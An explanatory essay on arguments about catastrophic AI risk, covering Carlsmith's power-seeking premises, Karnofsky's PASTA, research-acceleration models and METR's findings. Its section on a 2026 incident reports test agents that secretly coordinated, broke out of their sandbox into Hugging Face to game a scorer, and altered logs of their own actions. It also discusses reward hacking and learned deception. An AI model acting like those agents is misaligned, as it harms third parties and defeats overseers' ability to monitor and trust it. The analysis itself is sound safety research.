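Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced AI since the 1980s, argued in 2019 that society could automate its work with many specialized AI services instead of general-purpose agents. If he is right, the second premise may fail, because a system that translates documents or predicts the shapes of proteins does not need a model of what it could do with money. Carlsmith took this possibility seriously, and added that specialized tools often work better than general ones and that the danger of agents is a reason to build something else.

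He still expected agents, for three reasons. The most important is that they are useful. Running a company or a series of experiments involves choosing actions for their results in new situations, and it helps to understand how other people will react. Humans could do the planning and leave the rest to narrower systems, but the humans might become the slowest part of the operation, and competitors would be tempted to do without human planners.

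The other two reasons apply even if nobody wants an agent. Training one general planner and then adapting it might be the cheapest way to automate many tasks. Carlsmith compares this to a world where flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables. People there have an incentive to make flammable tables, though nobody wants a table for its flammability. A system might also learn to plan as a by-product of being trained only to predict text, without its developers realizing it.

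Events since 2021 have mostly supported Carlsmith, since AI companies now sell their models largely as agents. Drexler's alternative may still matter for safety, because narrow systems could help people monitor the agents, but it no longer gives much reason to doubt that companies will build agents.

### Whether the systems would want power badly enough

Carlsmith gives two main reasons why developers might fail to give a system the objectives they want. The first is that they usually have to train it on a stand-in for what they want, and the system may satisfy the stand-in without doing what they want. In one experiment, people rated an AI on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to hold its hand where it only appeared to be grasping the object. The second is that a system can learn the wrong objective even when the measure of success is perfect. If every maze in training has a green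 arrow at the exit, a system might learn to find green arrows, and it would go to the wrong place in a maze where the arrow was somewhere else.

Someone might then deploy the system anyway, because it had fooled its testers or because it was too useful to leave unused. Carlsmith imagines brilliant chimpanzees that could design vaccines and win elections but would take power for themselves in some circumstances. In his example, somebody would still let them work on a vaccine during a pandemic.

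The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help an AI achieve its goals but denies that much follows from this. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems wanting power so much, and caring so little about the consequences, that they would disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad thinks neither of the usual arguments for this claim works.

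One way to argue that AI would disempower humanity is to point to misalignment. Thorstad replies that a system could be misaligned because it cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The known examples of badly trained AI mostly involve very simple systems, and nothing in them resembles a willingness to overthrow humanity. He thinks language models are less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

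This is a good reply to anyone who expects a superintelligence to take instructions literally, but a weaker one to Carlsmith, who assumed that capable systems would understand what people want and worried that they might not be motivated by it. A system could understand honesty very well without being motivated to be honest, so asking it about honesty would not reveal much about its motives.

The other approach is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about agents that choose the best actions for whatever rewards they have. In a simplified case, a patient agent can either let itself be switched off or enter a room with two positions and stay in whichever it prefers. There are three places to end up and six ways to assign three different rewards to them. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of the six, so avoiding it is best in the other four. With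 a thousand places to end up, being switched off would be best for only one assignment in a thousand.

Thorstad objects that nobody picks an AI's values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that does not mean a decent person only narrowly avoided being a criminal. He also describes an agent that can enter, but never leave, "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same counting shows that most agents would choose to go there. Either we can easily make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland, or the number of available states is little evidence of what a trained system will want. The second conclusion is surely right, so the theorems cannot replace evidence about training.

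Carlsmith's argument can still hold despite this criticism, because he cited the theorems only as a formal version of his own reasoning. His fourth premise also requires only that some deployed systems seek enough power to do great damage, not that a wide range of AI systems want to rule the world. Thorstad's criticism is most effective against the 40% for the third premise. If a reader thought that training usually works and lowered this number to 10%, the total would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%, or to about 2% if APS systems are treated as certain.

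In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) makes a related objection, though he also worries about AI systems acting against human wishes. He thinks the step from having goals to seeking power relies on hidden assumptions, because trained models have many human-like motives instead of one coherent goal. Carlsmith joined Anthropic, Amodei's company, in November 2025 to help design the character of its models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than he thought the median person there was.

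### Carlsmith's restatement

By then Carlsmith had conceded part of the point, writing in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) that people, himself included, often leave instrumental convergence too vague. He argued that one has to ask whether seeking power would be an AI's best option overall, considering everything it cares about, and not only whether it has some reason to seek power.

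He therefore adds several requirements to the three that define an APS system. The AI's planning must drive its behavior in the case at hand, and it must consider seizing power as an option and stick to the plan long enough to carry it out. At least part of its motivation must concern the effects of its actions on the world, over a period long enough for the power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to steal computers, even if they would help.

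The incentives must also favor the attempt. Carlsmith's example is an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system to steal $10 million. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live under a false name abroad. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money (*A*), how much she minds lying and stealing to get it (*I*), how much she fears getting caught (*F*) and how satisfied she is with her present job (*S*). If *p* is her chance of success, one can write the condition for stealing roughly as

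*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

Suppose that *A* is 10, *I* is 3, *F* is 8 and *S* is 2. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of success, the left side is −0.5, and she stays honest. If she were 99% sure of success, the left side would be about 6.9, and she would steal the money, though her character would be the same.

Carlsmith uses this to explain why older writing about superintelligence made power-seeking look almost inevitable. That writing concerned an AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an AI need not fear failure, so *F* drops out. If it objects to killing people, it can probably find a way that avoids killing, so *I* shrinks as well. The only remaining question is whether it would be at least slightly better off controlling the world. For a weaker AI the other terms still matter, and developers can influence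 them. They can make takeover harder and more likely to fail, and they can try to train an AI that does not want to take over. Societies use a similar mixture of measures to prevent crime.

This restatement brings Carlsmith closer to Thorstad, since both now think the usefulness of power proves little by itself. They differ about what to expect. Carlsmith thinks companies are already trying to build AI with most of the planning and motivation he describes, because a good AI employee would need them. He is much less sure about the incentives, but he thinks humanity is heading for a situation in which its safety depends on AI systems either not wanting to take power or failing when they try.

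### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when some of them broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, which they should have been unable to do. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

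A mistake in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them rather than give up. They already had a way to produce the right answers but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the right answers would have been enough.

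The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and they joined in anyway. This is a problem for Thorstad's reliance on what language models understand. Amodei's description of their motives seems more accurate. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group, which a system that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do. But their mixed motives did not stop them from attacking another company.

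The incident is good evidence for the mechanism behind Carlsmith's fourth premise. Nobody asked for access to Hugging Face, and it was useful to the agents only as a means to a passing score. They sought it over several days, for a goal they would have had no reason to pursue after the test. Their incentives were also unusually bad, in the terms of Carlsmith's restatement, because an agent with an impossible task could expect to fail if it obeyed the rules and so had little to lose by breaking them.

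The incident does not show that the fourth premise is true. Breaking into one company falls far short of $1 trillion of damage, and the models involved were not deployed products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to a research model available only inside OpenAI, and says the models were running with reduced safeguards. METR's account also gives no sign that the agents sought lasting power over anyone. Their activity died down when many of the test runs ended on July 12, though METR does not know why so many ended then.

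METR's evidence also has limits. OpenAI supplied it and could remove confidential details, although METR says that every important redaction was mentioned. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. But the general pattern does not depend on this one case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated the intentions of developers or users.

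### Warning shots and correction

Carlsmith expected incidents like this, which he calls warning shots. They are one reason he gives the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, since people might respond to them before the damage reached $1 trillion. Weak systems will probably misbehave before strong ones do, and they will get caught. Governments and companies could then change their rules and products, as many countries did with nuclear power after its accidents.

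An AI that wanted to take over would face practical difficulties too. An AI better than the best individual hacker may still be worse than a well-equipped team, which will have AI of its own. Building more computing power takes factories that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Carlsmith gives the fifth premise, that AI will go on to disempower nearly everyone, only a 40% chance because $1 trillion of damage is still far short of disempowerment. Hurricane Katrina cost about a sixth of that amount, and one estimate that Carlsmith cites puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, yet humanity remained in charge after both. Unlike a hurricane, though, an AI might try to prevent people from repairing the damage.

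He gives several reasons why warnings may not be enough. Developers may correct the behavior they saw without correcting its cause. If they penalize an AI for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting when they will get caught, so the warnings could become rarer while the problem gets worse, and developers might think they had solved it. Some companies or governments may understand the danger and carry on anyway, as they have with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem.

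Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. Her guess about future systems fits what happened in July, when the agents spent much of their effort learning to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but more skillful agents might have left no detectable traces.

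Few people dispute the sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence would lead machines to discover what is truly good and build a better future than humans would have, since a more intelligent version of a program built to lose at chess would only be better at losing. He thinks that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, but he wants people to make that decision deliberately, after they have learned much more about what such systems are and what they may deserve.

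## PASTA: automating science and technology

Carlsmith's argument fails if AI systems don't seek power, or don't seek it strongly enough. Much of the danger Karnofsky described in the same year would remain. He focused on how fast AI could make discoveries, and an AI system can discover a new poison without having goals of its own.

### What PASTA has to do

PASTA, the "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", has to do essentially everything humans now do to speed up science and technology, from reading papers and having ideas to designing experiments and working out how to manufacture whatever comes of them. (Karnofsky apologizes for the acronym in a footnote, but thinks it makes his essays slightly more fun to read.)

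PASTA can be a single system or a collection of them. One program might propose molecules for a drug while others plan the tests and check the results for mistakes. None of them could do a scientist's whole job, but together they would count as PASTA once nobody had to step in to fill a gap. PASTA also doesn't have to be general, so it could be useless at running a restaurant or teaching eight-year-olds. The definition doesn't require goals, though Karnofsky says PASTA systems could have objectives of their own, depending on the details.

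To show how ordinary machine learning might produce PASTA, he imagines training an AI on a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves would include downloading a paper or designing an experiment, and a panel of human judges would rate how much progress the AI was causing. He admits that this would be wildly impractical, and thinks it more likely that companies would train different AIs for different jobs, using records of how people do them, and then train "manager" AIs to divide up the work. AIs could also replace the human judges. For example, an AI might learn to recognize original papers from the citations that earlier papers went on to receive, and its ratings could then help train an AI that writes papers. Nobody would have to aim at PASTA, because companies would build systems for their own purposes, each with its own source of revenue, until together the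 systems could do everything that used to need a human.

The definition leaves out how much faster science has to go. "Speeding up" could mean 10% faster or a thousand times faster. Karnofsky clearly means a dramatic speedup, since he writes about an explosion of progress, but the definition alone doesn't imply one. He also needs an argument about what would happen once machines did the research.

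### More ideas, more researchers, more ideas

He argues that AI researchers would have new ideas, some of which would make it possible to run more AI researchers, who would then have more ideas. For instance, a more efficient chip or algorithm would let the same budget pay for more copies.

Computers have helped scientists for decades without starting this loop, because people still had to come up with the new ideas. The number of people who can do that grows slowly. It takes about 25 years to raise and educate a scientist, and people in rich countries tend to have fewer children, so a richer world does not automatically produce many more scientists. Copying a trained AI takes about as long as copying a large file, though each copy needs chips to run on. Karnofsky points out that PASTA systems could also make temporary copies of themselves, run at different speeds and edit their own "minds"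 to become better at research.

Karnofsky says that last ability might cause an intelligence explosion, which is very fast AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI systems. AI wouldn't have to become cleverer than people to start one, in his view, because enough copies of a PASTA that was only as good as humans at making more PASTA could do it.

### Weapons and objectives

Karnofsky describes two ways PASTA could lead to catastrophe. It could discover technology capable of wiping people out, such as bioweapons or robot armies, which people then use for their own purposes. PASTA systems could also acquire objectives that conflict with human ones and try to fool or defeat people to achieve them. The two could combine if a system with its own objectives manipulated people into using a weapon it had designed.

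He offers several guesses about where such objectives might come from. AI trained to advance science might get into the habit of taking every opportunity to do so, and might want to fill the galaxy with space settlements devoted to science. AI trained to make money, with research as a sideline, might simply seek money and power. A system might also get a positive signal in training whenever it gained control of more electricity, because scientific and commercial success often brings more electricity with it. It might then come to want electricity for its own sake, and nobody would notice the difference until it was powerful. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but many of them care more about status or enjoyment.

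Developers could easily miss such an objective. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess and Go superbly, consists mostly of a vast set of numbers, so nobody can look inside it and find a rule like "Control the center of the board". Karnofsky expected PASTA to be just as hard to read. He also thought that several PASTA systems with different goals might fight one another, with people only partly in control of them.

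Only the danger from PASTA's own objectives requires it to be an agent. The case that PASTA is dangerous depends more on its speed. If it made discoveries no faster than people do, it would be a cheap substitute for existing universities and companies, which took centuries to produce weapons that could kill a large share of humanity.

Fast research is dangerous because the institutions that deal with new weapons are slow. The first nuclear test took place in 1945, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. In those 23 years, engineers developed hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. If research had moved ten times as fast, this would have taken a little over two years, and it is hard to believe that diplomats would have sped up as much.

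PASTA would also speed up the discovery of vaccines and other defenses, and the definition doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. But discovery is only the first step, because a defense usually has to reach a great many people before it works. In software security, for example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers its strongest models to look for flaws, had found 37,966 suspected flaws by November 2, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, could find only 217 that anyone had publicly fixed. Anthropic said in October that it did not have enough people to check what the models were finding.

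Many of the findings are worthless, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, had analyzed 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. Of these, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, and the six he had confirmed were of low severity. According to Garrity, attackers are exploiting almost none of the Glasswing flaws. Still, AI has made finding flaws much faster than sorting and repairing them, and an attacker who has a real flaw can use it without doing either.

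### When the loop accelerates

Whether research by machines would keep getting faster depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Economists who study growth often use an equation of this kind:

g = c·S^λ·A^(−β)

Here *g* is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, *A* is the size of that stock, *S* is the amount of research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. It is probably below 1, since researchers often duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 74%. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress gets as ideas accumulate. If β is 1, doubling the stock of ideas halves the growth rate unless effort increases.

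With a fixed number of scientists, then, growth keeps slowing. It holds steady only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β, so ideas then grow at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ is 0.8, β is 1 and the number of researchers rises by 1% a year, ideas can grow by only 0.8% a year in the long run. There is good evidence that the problem is real. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it had in the early 1970s.

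PASTA could change this by making *S* depend on *A*. Suppose the world can run twice as many AI researchers each time the stock of ideas doubles. Replacing *S* with *A* in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of the stock takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one year. The values of λ and β are illustrative, not estimates.

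| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.8, β = 0.8 | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 19% shorter | the same | 15% longer |
| Second doubling | 0.81 years | 1 year | 1.15 years |
| Tenth doubling | 8 weeks | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Ten doublings multiply the stock of ideas by about a thousand, and a modest change in β determines whether they take 4.7 years or 20. When β is 0.5, the equation also implies that the stock becomes infinite after about 5.3 years. That can't happen, so something the equation leaves out would have to stop the process first.

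PASTA could be dangerous even if λ is less than β. It might arrive with a large one-time jump in research effort, because its owners could run many copies at once. If it were equivalent to 100 times as many researchers, and λ were 0.8, progress would immediately become about 40 times faster. To take the worst case for the feedback loop, suppose there are no chips for further copies and β is 1. Progress would return to its old speed once the stock of ideas had grown about 40-fold, which is a little over five doublings. Together, those doublings would take only about 1.4 times as long as a single doubling took at the old speed.

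Nobody knows the true values of λ and β for science as a whole, and they may well differ between fields.

### Experiments, chips and factories

The equation has no term for laboratories, and the most common objection to an explosion is that thinking is not the bottleneck in research. PASTA automates human work, but much of the time that research takes is spent waiting. Cells take a certain time to divide. A trial to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, however clever the people or machines running it are. If waiting takes up a tenth of a project, infinitely fast researchers could finish it only ten times as fast, and if it takes up half, only twice as fast.

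One reply is that the share of research time spent waiting isn't fixed. Better researchers would choose more informative experiments, run more of them side by side and replace some with simulations, though this would speed up work on cells in a dish more than a five-year trial. Another reply is that these bottlenecks would slow down cures more than weapons, because some of the longest delays in medicine exist to protect patients, and someone who wanted to spread a disease would not need a clinical trial.

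Computing power is a bottleneck for AI research itself. AI systems doing the research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. A new training method may work on a small model but fail on a large one, and testing it at scale can take a great deal of computing power. Making more chips requires more factories. PASTA might design a better factory in an afternoon, but building it would still take much longer.

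Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out how tight the bottlenecks in AI research are. He started from Anthropic's 2026 report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as they had before AI, and assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on coding. If researchers can partly substitute code for other work, in the way one standard economic model assumes, research output would rise by a factor of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8.

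The alternative is a strict bottleneck, where every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding could then at most double a researcher's output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Researchers would also have had no use for more than twice as much code, but they were producing eight times as much. So either the bottleneck isn't strict or a lot of the code is unnecessary. Kwa concluded that AI had plausibly more than doubled what each researcher got done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. His assumption that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line from before 2025 seems doubtful. A team can also test many more ideas than it used to without finding good ones any more often.

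### Research or everything else

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, rejects the focus on research. It argues that research explains only part of economic growth, and that much of the rest comes from giving each worker more machines, buildings and other equipment. AI that did ordinary jobs would raise output directly, and the extra output could pay for more chips and robots to do more jobs. The paper also argues that research is harder to automate than it looks, because scientists also handle equipment, manage people and deal with things that go wrong. By the time AI could replace scientists completely, it could probably replace most other workers too, and the economy would already have changed radically.

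This is a strong argument about where economic growth will come from, but it has less to do with danger. A bioweapon adds nothing to economic output, and a small research program could produce one while most of the economy carried on as usual. AI companies also have reasons to automate research early, because their researchers are expensive, work mostly on computers, and do work the companies understand better than nursing or plumbing.

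The order of events in 2026 fits poorly with Erdil and Barnett's argument. AI was settling famous mathematical problems in the same autumn that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on a test of ordinary workplace automation. They could fairly answer that proving theorems is a small and unusual part of research, and that science is still some way from being completely automated.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the narrowest version of the loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. They asked whether automating AI research alone would be enough, even if nobody built more chips. Better algorithms would let the existing chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who would then find better algorithms. The loop is the same as before, with *A* now standing for the efficiency of AI software, and again it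 accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

Eth and Davidson judged it plausible that the loop would accelerate, based on data on how much research it has taken to make algorithms more efficient. They thought the time needed to train each new model would slow the process but not necessarily stop it. This evidence is limited because computing power was growing quickly in the years the data come from. Some of the progress may have come from running more and larger experiments, an advantage that a company with a fixed stock of chips would not have.

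If Eth and Davidson are right, AI could improve enormously before it did any laboratory experiments. That would not be PASTA, since better AI software is only a small part of science and technology. The improved AI could then supply biology or robotics with far more researchers than any human institution has. Aschenbrenner's forecast, which includes millions of automated AI researchers, depends on this route.

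### AI research at Anthropic

METR has made the most thorough attempt so far to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

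METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

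Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration at Anthropic is not real.

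Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated also depends on which models one counts. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress made one big jump, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included.

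Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training computation more quickly. It guessed AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. People at Anthropic who used its most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

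That number is hard to reconcile with a company moving twice as fast. The staff may be overestimating, as people often do when a tool spares them tedious work. They also had the model for only part of the year METR measured. But bottlenecks would produce a gap like this, because people would finish their own tasks much sooner and then wait for chips, experiments or decisions. METR looked for bottlenecks and found no sign of any that would significantly hold back progress over the following 12 months. It said its view of them had changed several times as it received more information, so it was not confident.

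Karnofsky's loop depends on the acceleration continuing to grow as the models improve. A doubling could be the start of the loop or a one-time gain from giving researchers a good tool. METR learned that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though it saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's dates depend on a trend in the company's own data continuing, and the last few tasks that need a person may take longest to automate. But the recent acceleration has been greater than some researchers expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to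 1.3 for the year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of these conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a separate review of Anthropic's own risk report, METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

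### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, AI has gone beyond assisting people. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 long-standing problems it had tried, or about 9%, in a matter of weeks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that each solution took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), in most cases the model worked from a single prompt telling it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

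OpenAI supplied computer-checkable proofs for 127 of the problems and did not say which problems the model had failed to solve. It has since withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, and none of those three came with such a proof.

On November 20, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the organizations that maintain Lean and its main library of proofs announced that they had full confidence in the proof, as Singal (2026) recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*.

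These companies may have picked out their successes. To avoid that bias, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, then counts how many had been resolved and when. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through a huge number of cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

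Thirty-two in half a year is 16 times the pace of the best earlier year. This may be the clearest case yet of AI greatly speeding up a whole field of discovery, but it isn't evidence of a 16-fold increase in *g*, because famous problems are a small and unusual sample of what mathematicians do. Much of the value of a hard problem also comes from the new ideas and questions people develop while they struggle with it. Shortly after OpenAI's model solved another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, 28 Fields Medal winners warned that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians signed their letter.

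The loop also needs discoveries that help make more AI, and so far the mathematics has contributed little to that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One of them concerns matrix multiplication, the operation on which AI models spend most of their computing power. It shows that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n* to the power of 2.25, compared with *n* cubed for the method taught in schools. A practical version could make AI cheaper to run, which would be a direct example of Karnofsky's loop. But according to Mowshowitz, nobody has found a case where the new method is faster. Aaronson expects that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 sets of papers, they would find practical uses for some of them. He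 adds that people might also leave that work to AI.

### The parts that need hands

Mathematics is a special case because checking an answer can take so little effort. In Karnofsky's imaginary training game, a panel of judges had to decide whether the AI had advanced science. In mathematics, Lean can do part of that job. It can check thousands of proofs a day, but it can't determine whether a theorem is interesting. METR's estimate has a similar limit, since it concerns well-specified tasks. PASTA also includes choosing which questions are worth asking, which neither METR's estimate nor djbinder's count measures.

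AI's results with proofs and code don't cover laboratory work or manufacturing. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that a physicist with two good theories still needs an experiment to choose between them. This matters more the further a field is from pure deduction. To count as PASTA, AI would also have to do the human part of this work: build the apparatus, notice that a sample has gone bad, and work out why a process that succeeded in a flask fails in a factory. Better software may well make robots good at these things soon, but success with proofs and code is weak evidence that it will, because a robot cannot practice on a real chemical plant as easily as a model can practice on theorems.

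So the AI of late 2026 is not PASTA, even if it does some of PASTA's work very well. How much this limits the danger depends on what the AI discovers. Both weapons Karnofsky named, bioweapons and robot armies, would require someone to make physical things. But the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found in the internet's cryptography are mathematical, and an attack based on them might need only computers.

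## The drop-in remote worker

Aschenbrenner's concept leaves out laboratories and factories, because it covers only what a person can do from a desk at home. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he describes an AI agent that joins a company and goes through onboarding like any new employee. It messages colleagues on Slack, uses the same software they do, and can go away for weeks to finish a big project by itself. He calls this a drop-in remote worker. It could do any job that a person can do remotely, which includes most programming but very little nursing. (The "situational awareness" of his title is people's grasp of where AI is heading, and has nothing to do with Carlsmith's strategic awareness.)

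He treats the drop-in worker as roughly equivalent to AGI. He complains that other people have watered AGI down to mean a really good chatbot. He uses the term for a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs, including all the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

### From chatbot to colleague

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 was already intelligent enough to do a good part of many people's jobs, but couldn't put that intelligence to use. He used "unhobbling" to mean removing limits on what a trained model can do in practice. People would usually get a hard mathematics problem wrong if they had to answer with the first thing that came to mind, which is how early language models had to answer. The same models did much better once people got them to write out the intermediate steps. He also cites a set of METR's tasks on which three versions of GPT-4, all built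 on the same underlying model, scored 5% in raw form, 20% as OpenAI first released it, and nearly 40% by 2024, after further training and with better tools.

He thought a drop-in worker would need three more improvements of this kind.

One is onboarding. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or met the team. Such a person isn't much use yet, but will be in a month. He suggests that a model could catch up by taking in a very large amount of text at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials in its prompt.

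A drop-in worker must also be able to work alone for a long time. To show how far models were from this, Aschenbrenner converted tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, into human working time. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, so a week's thinking is 240,000 tokens.

| Tokens a model can use on one problem | Equivalent human working time |
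|---|---|
| Hundreds (ChatGPT in 2024) | A few minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek |
| Millions | Several months |

Models of the time went wrong or got stuck if they tried to think for longer than in the first row. Aschenbrenner thought that a fairly small amount of extra training might fix this by teaching them to notice their mistakes, make plans and try another approach. The conversion covers only the amount of thinking, so a model could write a million tokens about a project without making progress, just as a person could work on it for several months without making any.

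The last improvement, which he considers the most straightforward, is using a computer as a person does. ChatGPT in 2024 was like someone shut in a box who could only send and receive texts. A drop-in worker would join video calls, read shared documents and use the same applications as its colleagues.

### Why the effects could come suddenly

Aschenbrenner expected companies to have trouble adopting weaker systems. An insurer that wanted a chatbot to help with claims, for example, might have to build software to feed it the right documents, rewrite its procedures and decide who checks the answers. A drop-in worker would need much less of this, because it could use the procedures and software the insurer already has for people. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that adapting to the weaker systems would take longer than inventing the drop-in worker. Many companies would then still be struggling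 to adopt the weaker systems when the drop-in worker arrived, and the economic value of AI would jump, which he called a "sonic boom" effect.

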